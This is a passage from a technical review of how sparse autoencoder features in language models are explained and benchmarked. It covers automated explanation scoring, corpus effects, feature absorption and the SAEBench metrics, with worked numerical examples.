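| None (a random explanation) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Explanations based on a feature's strongest examples tend to be short and specific. They are better at ruling out text on which the feature is off, but their accuracy falls quickly on weaker activations. For example, one feature in layer 8 is on for words such as "buffer". The explainer described it as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects, when shown only the strongest examples. When shown examples from the whole range of activations, it also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93, and the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95.

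Weak examples can also make a feature's pattern harder to find. The strongest examples of a feature in layer 32 are about food, often leftovers, and an explanation based on them scored 0.89 in both tests. Given examples from the whole range, the explainer described tokens that "often precede or succeed prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession". That explanation scored 0.54 in detection, barely better than guessing.

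Paulo and colleagues describe random sampling as a compromise, since it covers more of a feature's behaviour than the strongest examples do, while sampling equally from every activation level can make explanations too broad. In their results, random and equal sampling score almost the same. If the levels are ordinary deciles, each with a tenth of the activating examples, a random sample of 40 has about four from each level, so the two methods are nearly the same. Bricken and colleagues had instead divided the range of activation values into equal intervals, which gives rare, strong activations much more weight.

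The advantage of broad sampling also depends on how explanations are scored. The activating excerpts used for scoring came equally from all ten deciles, which favored explanations based on a similar mix. EleutherAI had said the same about its earlier results. The non-activating excerpts were random, so the test, like top-and-random scoring, could miss explanations that are too broad.

To illustrate the problem, EleutherAI describes a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose each phrase accounts for half of the activating excerpts. The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it still scores close to 1 in detection because few random excerpts contain the word. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. It correctly rejects all 100 random excerpts but misses 50 of the 100 activating ones, so it scores much lower, at (50 + 100) / 200 = 0.75.

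Another check from the July experiments supports the same conclusion. EleutherAI had a language model write ten texts that should activate a feature, based only on the feature's explanation. For a significant fraction of 300 explanations, the texts did not activate the feature. The model may have been too weak to write suitable texts, or the explanations may have left out context required for activation. To make the test harder, EleutherAI also proposed taking non-activating text from features with similar decoder directions. Later methods use such contrasting examples.

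Other changes to the prompt made little difference. Showing the explainer 40 examples instead of 10 raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, and showing it 60 brought no further gain. Asking it to reason step by step did not help either.

Using a larger explainer, Llama 3.1 70B instead of 8B, raised the median fuzzing score from 0.70 to 0.76 and the median detection score from 0.70 to 0.74. Claude 3.5 Sonnet brought no clear further gain, with a median of 0.75 on both. The researchers had tuned the prompt for Llama, however, so Claude might do better with its own. Human-written explanations of 100 features scored 0.75 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection, but did better than the models' in simulation (0.36 against about 0.30). The choice of scorer also mattered. Replacing the 70B scorer with the 8B one lowered the median fuzzing score from 0.76 to 0.70, so scores from different scorers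 are not comparable.

The smaller dictionary of 16,000 features had a median fuzzing score of 0.73. Gemma's neurons scored 0.62, even when the researchers counted only the 32 most active neurons at each token, and a randomly initialised SAE scored 0.55. Scores differed much less between ways of sampling than between SAE features and neurons.

### The corpus

A feature can't be explained from text that never activates it. In the dictionary of 131,000 features, an average of 30% per layer activated fewer than 200 times in the 10 million tokens of RedPajama, and 15% never activated. The short blocks were part of the reason, since only 5% never activated with blocks of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training the SAE. The corpus also mattered. On the Pile, a public corpus closer to the SAE's training data, 15% activated fewer than 200 times and 1% never activated, even with blocks of 256 tokens.

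Only about 10% of the features in the 16,000-feature dictionary activated fewer than 200 times on RedPajama. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionary has more features specific to its training data. If so, the choice of corpus matters more as SAEs grow. Among features that activated often enough to explain, the corpus made little difference to the scores, with a median detection score of 0.74 on RedPajama and 0.76 on the Pile.

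Similar average scores don't show that the explanations would be the same, or that an explanation from one corpus holds in another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) had shown that what a neuron seems to respond to can depend on the corpus. They looked at which sentences most strongly activated neurons in the last layer of BERT, an older Google language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

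Two people examined sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets but in only 14% of the random sets. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Random directions in the activation space produced patterns just as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern in one dataset is poor evidence that a neuron has a meaning.

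Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to geometry. Sentences from each dataset occupy their own region of the activation space, and a simple classifier could tell most of the datasets apart. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore come from a different part of the space for each dataset. Because nearby sentences tend to be similar, an observer will usually find a pattern, but it may describe that part of the space rather than the direction. The researchers recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. SAE features may be less prone to this problem than neurons, but delphi's usual procedure of explaining and scoring on one corpus would not reveal it.

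Changing the SAE may sharpen explanations more than showing the explainer more specialised text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, and explained the features with a version of Paulo and colleagues' method. The features they present have explanations such as "Infectious Mononucleosis" and "Hair Cells in Auditory System". For comparison, they present features from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's general-purpose SAEs for the same models, with explanations such as "The term 'often'" and "Articles 'a' and 'an'".

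The example texts are medical in both cases, so showing the explainer medical text was not enough to produce medical explanations for the general-purpose features. The difference more likely comes from the text the SAE was trained on, though these are selected examples and the dictionaries also differed in size. The F1 scores don't reflect the difference in usefulness, since the mononucleosis feature scored 1.00 and the feature for "often" scored 0.98.

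Even within medicine, explanations lose accuracy when the corpus changes. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained SAEs on embeddings of whole passages and questions instead of a language model's activations at each token. They produced explanations using text from CURE, a clinical search benchmark. A language model then used these explanations to predict which texts activate each feature. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.44 on other text from CURE, but only 0.23 to 0.33 on five other medical corpora. A list of each feature's most characteristic words did about as well as sentences written by a language model.

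### Neuronpedia

Most people who use explanations of SAE features look them up on Neuronpedia, a public website, rather than generating them. EleutherAI published its explanations for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B there. Johnny Lin created the site to collect explanations of neurons from volunteers. In 2024 he and Joseph Bloom shifted its focus to SAEs, starting with features of GPT-2 Small, as *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* describes. By 2026 visitors could search more than 50 million features and other directions, either by the wording of their explanations or by entering text to see which features it activates.

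Each feature has its own page. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a guide to these pages, lists the usual contents:

- one or more explanations, some with a score out of 100, which visitors can vote on or add to
- the text on which the feature is most active
- the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely as the next token (positive and negative logits)
- statistics, such as the share of tokens on which the feature is on
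- a box for testing the feature on new text, and a section for comments

Readers can also download the data behind a page. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 generated many of the explanations from only the strongest activations, so those explanations are likely to be narrow in the way Paulo and colleagues describe.

GPT-4o mini explained one feature on Neuronpedia as "technical descriptions of user interfaces and their functionalities", using the format from OpenAI's 2023 work on neurons. The page's examples come from 24,576 excerpts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. The feature is active on 0.041% of tokens, which would be about 1,300 tokens in a sample of that size. A feature active on one token in 50,000, the threshold of 200 in 10 million, would have only about 63. The explanation leaves out the tokens that the Neuronpedia feature makes more likely, which include "typical", "example" and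 "sample", as well as words for "example" in other languages. A newer method on the site, which Lin (2025) announced in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, also gives the explainer the tokens that a feature makes more likely.

A feature's Neuronpedia entry does not always include the data needed to check its explanation. In *Follow the Features*, Swift and Psounis (2026) used SAE features to choose training data for language models, and looked up the four features that their method ranked highest. Three had no stored activations to compare with an explanation, and one of those three had no explanation either. The fourth was explained as "numbers after quotes", but its strongest examples were spaces before numbers and the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's". Neuronpedia can generate new explanations on request, but Swift and Psounis describe the cost as a barrier.

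## How SAEBench measures a dictionary, 2024 to 2025

Explanations describe features one at a time, so they can't show which of two dictionaries is better. In 2024 several groups proposed tests for whole dictionaries. That December, Karvonen and colleagues released the first version of SAEBench, which combines eight metrics.

### Tests before SAEBench

Gao and colleagues used four metrics. Two were the model's prediction loss with the reconstruction in place and one-feature probes on 61 labelled tasks. The other two measured how simple a feature's inputs and effects are.

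For the inputs, Gao and colleagues used Neuron to Graph (N2G), a program that explains a feature as a set of token patterns. N2G takes a text that activates the feature and looks for the shortest ending that still produces at least half of the original activation. It then replaces the remaining tokens with padding and turns any token that makes no difference into a wildcard. Matching these patterns against new text takes very little computation, so the researchers could check for explanations that are too broad as well as too narrow. But N2G captures only very simple patterns and cannot describe a feature for sarcasm, for example.

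For the effects, they ablated a feature at one token and recorded how the model's score for every possible next token changed, at that position and at later ones. If $v$ is the list of changes and $n$ is its length, the share of scores affected is roughly

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\lVert v \rVert_1}{\lVert v \rVert_2}\right)^2$$

where $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes and $\lVert v \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If an ablation changes one of four scores by 3, the result is (3/3)² / 4 = 0.25. If it changes all four by 1, the result is (4/2)² / 4 = 1. SAE features in GPT-2 Small came out at 10% to 14%, and single entries of the residual stream at 60%. The metric rewards narrow effects, on the hypothesis that the features a model really uses have them.

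None of these four metrics tests whether a dictionary keeps related concepts apart. Their results also sometimes conflicted, as when a higher L0 improved the probe and ablation results but made the N2G explanations worse.

Board games offer a firmer standard because researchers know much of what a model has to represent to play them. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* covers two models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random games of Othello. The training data contained only lists of moves, but probes can recover the positions of the pieces from the models' activations. Chess has 12 kinds of piece (counting each colour separately) and 64 squares, which gives 768 yes-or-no properties such as "there is a white knight on f3".

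The study introduced two metrics. Coverage is the F1 score of the feature that best detects each property, averaged over all properties. Board reconstruction measures how well the features together predict the position. It uses only features that indicate some property with at least 95% precision in 1,000 games, and tests their predictions on 1,000 other games.

The best chess SAE scored 0.48 for coverage and 0.85 for board reconstruction. The scores can differ this much because many features respond to a combination of pieces. A feature that is on only when a knight on f3 stands next to a castled king misses most knights on f3, so it does badly on coverage, but several such features together can locate the knight. Linear probes scored 0.98 on both metrics, so the SAEs missed some of the information in the model's activations. Dictionaries of 8,192 features scored higher than dictionaries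 of 4,096, a difference that L0 and loss recovered did not show. However, the metrics apply only to these games and count only properties that the researchers thought to list.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied a task for which the features an ordinary language model uses were already partly known. GPT-2 Small can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had worked out which parts of the model do this and that they pass on the two names and their order. The researchers used these findings to build a dictionary by hand. Their feature for "the repeated name is John" is the average activation over prompts that repeat John, minus the average over all prompts. To change a name or the order, they subtracted one such feature from the activation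 and added another. In more than 80% of cases, the model then gave the same answer as it did with a real activation from a prompt with the new name or order.

Makelov and colleagues used this dictionary as a benchmark to test whether SAE reconstructions preserve the model's ability to do the task, whether changing a few SAE features can change a name or the order, and whether the features match these properties. SAEs trained on prompts of this kind had many matching features. Changing up to six of them could alter the order and, to a small extent, the name that appears once. With SAEs trained on web text, a clear effect often required changing 32 or more features, which was no better than with SAEs that had random decoder directions and were trained on the task prompts. The SAEs hadn't been tuned thoroughly, so better-tuned ones might do better. The larger obstacle is that the test requires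 a detailed account of how the model performs a task, and researchers have few of those.

### The design of SAEBench

SAEBench works with ordinary language models and doesn't require such an account. Karvonen and colleagues published a revised version with a paper in March 2025. They set five requirements for it. The metrics should cover many aspects of an SAE, from reconstruction to practical tasks, and other researchers should be able to add new ones easily. An evaluation should take at most one or two hours per SAE, a single script should run all of it, and repeating it should give the same scores.

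SAEBench's eight metrics cover four capabilities: how closely single features match known concepts (concept detection), how well people can understand the features (interpretability), how well the SAE preserves the model's behaviour (reconstruction), and how well it keeps independent concepts in separate features (feature disentanglement).

| Metric | Capability | What it measures | Minutes per SAE | Minutes of setup |
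|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered, reported with L0 | Reconstruction | Next-token prediction with the reconstruction in place | 9 | 0 |
| Autointerp | Interpretability | Whether explanations predict which excerpts activate a feature | 9 | 0 |
| *k*-sparse probing | Concept detection | Whether one or a few features detect a labelled concept | 3 | 15 |
| Absorption | Concept detection | Whether a general feature is off where a more specific one is on | 26 | 33 |
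| RAVEL | Disentanglement | Whether one fact about a city or person can change while others stay the same | 45 | 45 |
| Unlearning | Disentanglement | Whether the model can lose dangerous knowledge but keep the rest | 10 | 33 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Disentanglement | Whether removing a few features removes an unwanted cue from a probe | 6 | 22 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Disentanglement | Whether removing one class's features leaves other classes alone | 2 | 5 |

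Running all eight metrics on an SAE with 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B takes 110 minutes on one Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, after about two and a half hours of setup. Setup includes training probes and storing activations, which later evaluations can reuse. RAVEL takes 45 of the 110 minutes, and the 65-minute total in the paper's text evidently excludes it. At 110 minutes each, evaluating 200 SAEs would take one card about 15 days.

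Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine the metrics into a total score. Removing a concept from a model and reading an SAE's features require different strengths in the SAE, so any choice of weights would be arbitrary. The metrics also differ in scale and noise. Suppose one SAE has a loss recovered of 0.99 and an SCR score of 0.20, and another has 0.96 and 0.30. A plain average favours the second SAE, but only because the SCR scores are further apart. The 0.03 difference in loss recovered could matter more to a user who needs the model to keep working normally.

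Many of the metrics also depend strongly on L0, so testing one SAE with an L0 of 40 against another with an L0 of 150 is a poor way to compare their designs. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several SAEs of each design with L0 between 20 and 200 and comparing the resulting curves. For their own comparison, they trained more than 200 SAEs on the same text in the same order, covering seven designs, three dictionary sizes and six target L0 values.

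### Autointerp and sparse probing

The autointerp metric is similar to delphi's detection test. It covers 1,000 features that aren't dead and uses 2 million tokens from the Pile, in excerpts of 128 tokens. GPT-4o mini writes an explanation of each feature from excerpts with the active tokens marked. Some of these excerpts are the ones with the strongest activations, and the rest are sampled with probability proportional to activation.

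GPT-4o mini then judges 14 unmarked excerpts. Two have very strong activations, two come from a weighted draw and ten are chosen at random. The score is the share of correct answers, as in delphi's test.

Most features are off on most random excerpts. If a feature is off on all ten random excerpts, a judge that always answers "inactive" gets 10 of 14 right, or about 71%, without reading the explanation. In delphi's usual test, the same judge would get 50%. An autointerp score of 0.80 is therefore only about 30% of the way from this 0.71 baseline to a perfect score of 1.

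The mix also gives narrow explanations high scores. If an explanation fits the two strongest excerpts but neither of the weighted ones, and the judge correctly rejects the random excerpts, the score is 12/14, or about 86%. Explanations that are too broad may score even higher, as in the earlier tests with random excerpts.

Sparse probing tests features against labelled concepts, without using explanations of the features. SAEBench's version has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as recognising a person's profession from a biography, the language of a parliamentary speech or the programming language of a file. For each task, it averages every feature's activation over the tokens of each text. It then selects the *k* features whose averages differ most between texts with and without the concept, and trains a probe on those features alone. The score is the probe's accuracy on 1,000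 new texts.

Suppose three features have average activations of 2.0, 0.3 and 5.0 on French texts, and 0.1, 0.2 and 4.9 on other texts. The differences are 1.9, 0.1 and 0.1, so with *k* = 1 the probe uses the first feature. The third feature is the most active, but it doesn't help because it is almost equally active on all texts. Gao and colleagues probed every feature. Selecting by averages takes much less compute, but it can miss a feature that separates the texts cleanly if its values are small.

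SAEBench uses *k* = 1, 2 and 5. Karvonen and colleagues concentrate on *k* = 1 because a concept is easiest for people to find when it has a single feature. But if a model spreads a concept over several directions, a low score with *k* = 1 may reflect the model rather than a fault in the SAE. With *k* = 1, the 35 tasks also test at most 35 features, or about 0.05% of a dictionary of 65,000.

### Feature absorption

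A feature that passes a probing test may still be inactive on some texts where its concept is present. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described one cause of these gaps, which they called feature absorption, and traced it to the pressure for sparsity.

Absorption can occur whenever one concept implies another. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so an SAE with one feature for "starts with S" and another for "short" would need to activate both on this word. It can activate one fewer feature by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and leaving the general feature off. The reconstruction is just as good, but the general feature now responds to words that start with S, except "short".

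Suppose the two directions have length 1 and are at right angles, and "short" contains each with a strength of 1. With two separate features, L0 is 2 and the L1 penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions reproduces the same vector with a value of √2, or about 1.41, so L0 falls to 1 and the L1 penalty falls by 29%.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four known directions. When the four occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered all of them. When one direction occurred only together with a more common one, the SAE merged the common direction into the rarer direction's feature, and the common direction's feature stayed off whenever the rarer one was on. The two directions that remained independent were unaffected. Absorption can therefore occur even in a well-trained SAE, because it gives a lower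 loss in this situation.

They found the same pattern in a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 detects tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not activate on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead. Its decoder direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510's is. But it activates about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 does on other words, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction.

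Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this contribution. They gave it prompts of the form "dog has the first letter:" and ablated the features active on the word. For the word "short", ablating feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for the letter S. After they removed the "starts with S" component from feature 1085, ablating the rest of it had no significant effect. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

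When a feature splits, a user can find the parts and combine them, as with two features in one SAE that detect lowercase and uppercase L at the start of a token. Absorption leaves gaps that are harder to anticipate, because a feature for any common word may fire in place of the general one. "Starts with S" would seem a good explanation of feature 6510, but the feature does not fire on "short", and rewording the explanation would not make the feature a reliable detector. A feature meant to detect deception could have similar gaps.

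SAEBench measures absorption using the first letters of tokens, because every token's first letter is known. For each letter, it trains a probe on the model's activations and takes the probe's direction $p$ as the true direction of the concept. It then finds the main features for the letter by starting with the best single feature and adding another whenever this raises the F1 score of a sparse probe by more than 0.03, so that ordinary feature splitting doesn't count as absorption.

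The program then goes through the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly. A feature with value $a_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ contributes $a_i\,d_i \cdot p$ to the concept. If the main features contribute less than the full amount in the model's activation, and other features contribute some of it, the absorption score for that token is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{abs}} a_i\,d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{abs}} a_i\,d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\,d_i \cdot p}$$

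where "abs" stands for the absorbing features and "main" for the main ones. Suppose the activation at "short" contains 5 units of the "starts with S" direction, the main feature contributes 1 and the "short" feature contributes 3. The score is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. If 5 of 100 tokens have this score and the rest have 0, the average is 0.0375. SAEBench reports 1 minus the average, here about 0.96, so that higher is better.

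The definition of absorption has changed twice. Chanin and colleagues counted a case as absorption only if ablating the absorbing feature affected the model's spelling. This test doesn't work in later layers, because by then the model has copied the information to another token. In the December 2024 version of SAEBench, one other feature had to supply at least 40% of the concept's direction while the main features failed completely. Manual checks showed that main features often stay weakly active and that several features may share the absorption, so the 2025 version also counts partial and shared absorption.

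The current absorption settings have no minimum similarity to the probe, no minimum contribution and no limit on the number of absorbing features, so any feature that happens to point slightly in the concept's direction counts. If the main feature contributes 4.4 of the 5 units and 30 unrelated features contribute 0.02 each, the token's absorption score is 0.6 / 5 = 0.12, although no specific feature has taken over from the general one. A small absorption score may therefore reflect ordinary interference between directions.

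### RAVEL and unlearning

RAVEL measures whether researchers can use an SAE to change one fact in a model without disturbing related facts. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a test for many interpretability methods, with five kinds of subject, including cities, verbs and occupations. SAEBench uses two of these, cities (with their country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (with their country of birth, field and gender).

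The test for Paris and Tokyo goes as follows:

1. The model reads a prompt about Paris, such as "Paris is in the country of", and another text that mentions Tokyo. The SAE encodes the activations at the two city names.
2. A mask selects some of the features, and their values at "Tokyo" replace their values at "Paris".
3. The decoder turns the edited features back into an activation vector, which goes into the model in place of the original at "Paris".
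4. The model completes the prompt. If the mask was meant to change the country, the answer should now be "Japan".
5. The same edit on "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

The cause score is the share of prompts on which the targeted fact changes to the new value, and the isolation score is the share on which the other facts stay the same. The final score is their average:

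$$\text{Disentangle} = \frac{\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation}}{2}$$

A cause score of 0.7 and an isolation score of 0.9 average to 0.8. The scale effectively starts near 0.5, because a mask that copies nothing and a mask that copies everything both average about 0.5 if the SAE reconstructs activations well. Copying nothing gives a cause score near 0 and an isolation score near 1, and copying everything reverses them.

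A perfect score may also be impossible. Huang and colleagues point out that a model may not store two facts separately, and that a city's country implies its continent. Karvonen and colleagues trained a more flexible method, which can also learn new directions in the activation space, and it reached 0.87. An SAE that scored 0.80 would therefore be only 0.07 below the best known result.

SAEBench trains a mask to choose which SAE features to copy. It uses 7,000 training examples, half of which reward changing the targeted fact and half of which reward keeping the other facts unchanged, and then tests the mask on 3,000 more. The score doesn't depend on how many features the mask copies. A good result therefore shows that some set of features separates the facts, but that set may be too large for a person to examine.

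The unlearning metric measures whether a model can lose dangerous knowledge while keeping the rest. The dangerous knowledge comes from WMDP-bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology with an accompanying collection of texts. SAEBench discards features that are on more than 0.1% or 1% of the time in Wikipedia text, depending on the setting, then picks the 10 or 20 remaining features that are on most often in the biology texts. Whenever one of these features turns on, SAEBench sets it to a negative value between −25 and −200. Feature values are normally zero or higher, so a negative value both removes the feature and pushes the model away from the feature's direction.

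Two limits on Wikipedia activity, two numbers of features and four negative values make 16 settings. For each, the program measures accuracy on WMDP-bio and on unrelated exam questions about US history, geography, computer science and human ageing. It counts only questions that the unedited model answers correctly in every order of the options, so both accuracies start at 100%. Settings that lower accuracy on the unrelated questions to 99% or less are excluded, and the lowest remaining WMDP-bio accuracy determines the result. Here is an example with three settings:

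| Setting | Accuracy on unrelated questions | Accuracy on WMDP-bio |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99.5% | 80% |
| B | 99.2% | 65% |
| C | 97.0% | 35% |

Setting C removes the most dangerous knowledge but does too much damage elsewhere, so the SAE's result comes from setting B.

None of the unrelated questions are about biology, so an SAE that removed harmless biology knowledge along with the hazardous kind wouldn't score any lower. A good score therefore doesn't show that its features separate the two. The metric also needs a model that answers the test questions correctly before any unlearning. Gemma 2 2B did well enough on only one of the existing unlearning tests, so SAEBench measures unlearning on a single subject.

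### Removing a concept from a probe: SCR and TPP

Changing a few features by a large amount can alter a model's behaviour even if the relevant concept is spread over many others. Success in RAVEL or unlearning therefore doesn't show that a small group of features contains the whole concept. SCR and TPP set features to zero instead. If other features also carry the concept, some of it remains and the score is lower.

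*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced both metrics. SCR automates SHIFT, a method in which a person looks through the features that influence a classifier and removes those that are irrelevant to its task. Suppose we want a probe that distinguishes professors from nurses, but all the professors in its training data are men and all the nurses are women. The probe can learn profession, gender or a mixture of the two. Gender is a spurious cue because it works in the training data but not in general.

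We then test the probe on a balanced set, with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The correct answer for profession and the correct answer for gender are the same for half of these people and opposite for the other half, so the probe's accuracies on profession and gender can't average more than (100% + 50%) / 2 = 75%. In the 2024 experiments, a probe on Pythia-70M scored 72% on profession and 77% on gender, so it had learned a good deal about both.

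To find the features that carry gender, the program trains another probe to detect gender and gives each feature an attribution score:

$$I = (d \cdot P)\,(\bar{a}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\text{neg}})$$

Here $d$ is the feature's decoder direction, $P$ is the direction of the gender probe, and the two averages are the feature's mean activations on texts with and without the target label, such as "female". If $d \cdot P$ is 0.5 and a feature averages 3 on women's biographies and 1 on men's, its score is 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1. The score is 0 if the feature has the same average on both groups, however closely $d$ aligns with $P$.

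The program sets the features with the largest scores, positive or negative, to zero and runs the original biased probe again. The SCR score is the improvement in accuracy on profession as a share of the largest possible improvement:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy before the ablation, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession without the bias. If these are 0.60, 0.75 and 0.95, the score is (0.75 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60), or about 0.43. If the ablation also removes information about profession, accuracy can fall below $A_{\text{base}}$, which makes the score negative.

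The score's sensitivity depends heavily on the starting accuracy. In this example, one more percentage point of accuracy after the ablation adds about 0.03 to the score. With a starting accuracy of 0.90, it would add 0.20. SAEBench averages the score over eight pairs of classes, four from biographies and four from Amazon reviews. In the Amazon pairs, the spurious cue is whether the review is positive or negative.

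In the best 2024 result on Pythia-70M, accuracy on profession rose from 72% to 91% and accuracy on gender fell from 77% to 52%, close to guessing. On Gemma 2 2B, the biased probe relied mainly on profession, so Karvonen and colleagues had to remove profession features to improve accuracy on gender, which rose from 64% to 83%. SCR is therefore better understood as a test of whether two concepts have separate features than as a measure of how well an SAE removes gender bias.

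The SCR score also depends on how many features are ablated. SAEBench tries six values from 5 to 500 and mainly reports 20, which Karvonen and colleagues consider a practical number for a person to examine. It also adds the SAE's reconstruction error back after the ablation, so that only the removed features change. Any gender information the SAE failed to reconstruct therefore stays available to the probe, so poor reconstruction can limit the score even when the features are cleanly separated.

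TPP works with any dataset that sorts texts into several classes, whereas SCR needs data in which two labels can be made to coincide. For biographies, SAEBench uses separate probes to detect accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. It finds the features with the highest positive attribution for one profession, sets them to zero and tests all five probes. If the professions have separate features, only that profession's probe should get worse.

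Suppose three of the probes each have an accuracy of 0.95 before any ablation:

| Features removed | Dentist probe | Attorney probe | Filmmaker probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Attorney | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Filmmaker | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The targeted probes lose 0.30, 0.25 and 0.35, an average of 0.30. In the six other cases, the average loss is about 0.01. The TPP score is the difference between these averages, about 0.29. In symbols, with $A_j$ for the accuracy of probe $j$ before the ablation and $A_{i,j}$ for its accuracy after the removal of class $i$'s features:

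$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

The SAEBench paper prints the differences the other way round, as $A_{i,j} - A_j$, which would make the score in this example −0.29. The reported scores are positive for successful ablations, so they must be based on drops in accuracy. The 2024 paper has the same reversed sign and also prints maxima where SAEBench prints means.

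TPP has a lower maximum score than most of the other metrics. If half of a probe's test texts belong to its class, chance accuracy is 0.5. A probe that drops from 0.95 to chance loses only 0.45, so even a perfect separation would score about 0.45.

The 2024 versions of SCR and TPP had an optional check that the removed features were interpretable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how closely each feature was related to the concept, based on the feature's strongest examples and the tokens it makes more likely. These ratings agreed only moderately with human labels. Scores with and without the check had a correlation of 0.81 for SCR and 0.88 for TPP. SAEBench omits the check to save money and avoid the judge's biases.

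Without the interpretability check, features can score well even if nobody could say what they mean. When Karvonen and colleagues left out the check on Gemma 2 2B, an untrained SAE with random weights did relatively well on TPP. About 9,000 of its features were active at each token, nearly four times the number of entries in the activation vector. They thought this density explained the result, and the scores with and without the check became similar once training had made the SAE sparser. A high TPP score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the SAE's L0.

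## SAEBench's results and the comparison with simple baselines, 2025 to early 2026

Karvonen and colleagues ran these metrics on the SAEs they had trained, which cover one middle layer in each of two language models, Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. Each SAE has about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features. Most of the conclusions come from the Gemma SAEs with 65,000 features, where the designs differed most clearly.

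### How the designs compared

Good reconstruction did not predict good results on the other metrics. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed activations best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth in reconstruction but came first on five of the eight metrics when L0 was between 40 and 200: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. They often lost this lead above 200. ReLU SAEs, which ranked last in reconstruction, had the best one-feature probing results at an L0 above 200.

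Of the five wins, the one on absorption is expected, because Matryoshka SAEs were designed to reduce it. Their win on SCR is more informative, because SCR tests something the design does not directly target. The margins on both were large, at 30% to 40%. However, the SCR advantage did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think such a small model represents professions and demographics too weakly for the test to work.

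The win on sparse probing means less because all the designs scored within a narrow range. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested the Gemma SAEs with 16,000 features on 113 labelled datasets, using probes that each took 16 features as input. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better and had higher autointerp scores. But absorption got worse with size in every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and SCR got worse in most. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting spreads a concept over more features in larger dictionaries, so removing 20 features removes less of it. A simpler possible explanation is that 20 features are a smaller share of a larger dictionary. To test this explanation, they compared dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000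 features while varying the number of removed features from 5 to 500. SCR improved with size only for Matryoshka and ReLU SAEs, and the ReLU scores were still very low.

All the SAEs trained on the same 500 million tokens, so the larger ones had less data per feature, and longer training might reduce the decline. But Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs, with up to a million features, showed the same pattern. As an SAE gets larger, it can therefore gain features that are easy to explain while broad concepts become harder to find in it.

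No single L0 was best on every metric. A low L0 often improved autointerp scores, while a high L0 improved reconstruction and scores on RAVEL and TPP, and reduced absorption. Sparse probing and SCR scores sometimes peaked in between. RAVEL and TPP scores were highest at an L0 above 400, well above the usual range of 20 to 200, perhaps because a very sparse SAE has to combine several concepts in one feature. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

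The SAEBench paper also lists several limits. The metrics that use labelled concepts test only a small part of each dictionary, and some are noisy. The results may not hold for other models or layers. In Gemma Scope, for example, unlearning scores were close to zero in the deepest layer tested, regardless of dictionary size. No score measures what a researcher might learn by examining features by hand.

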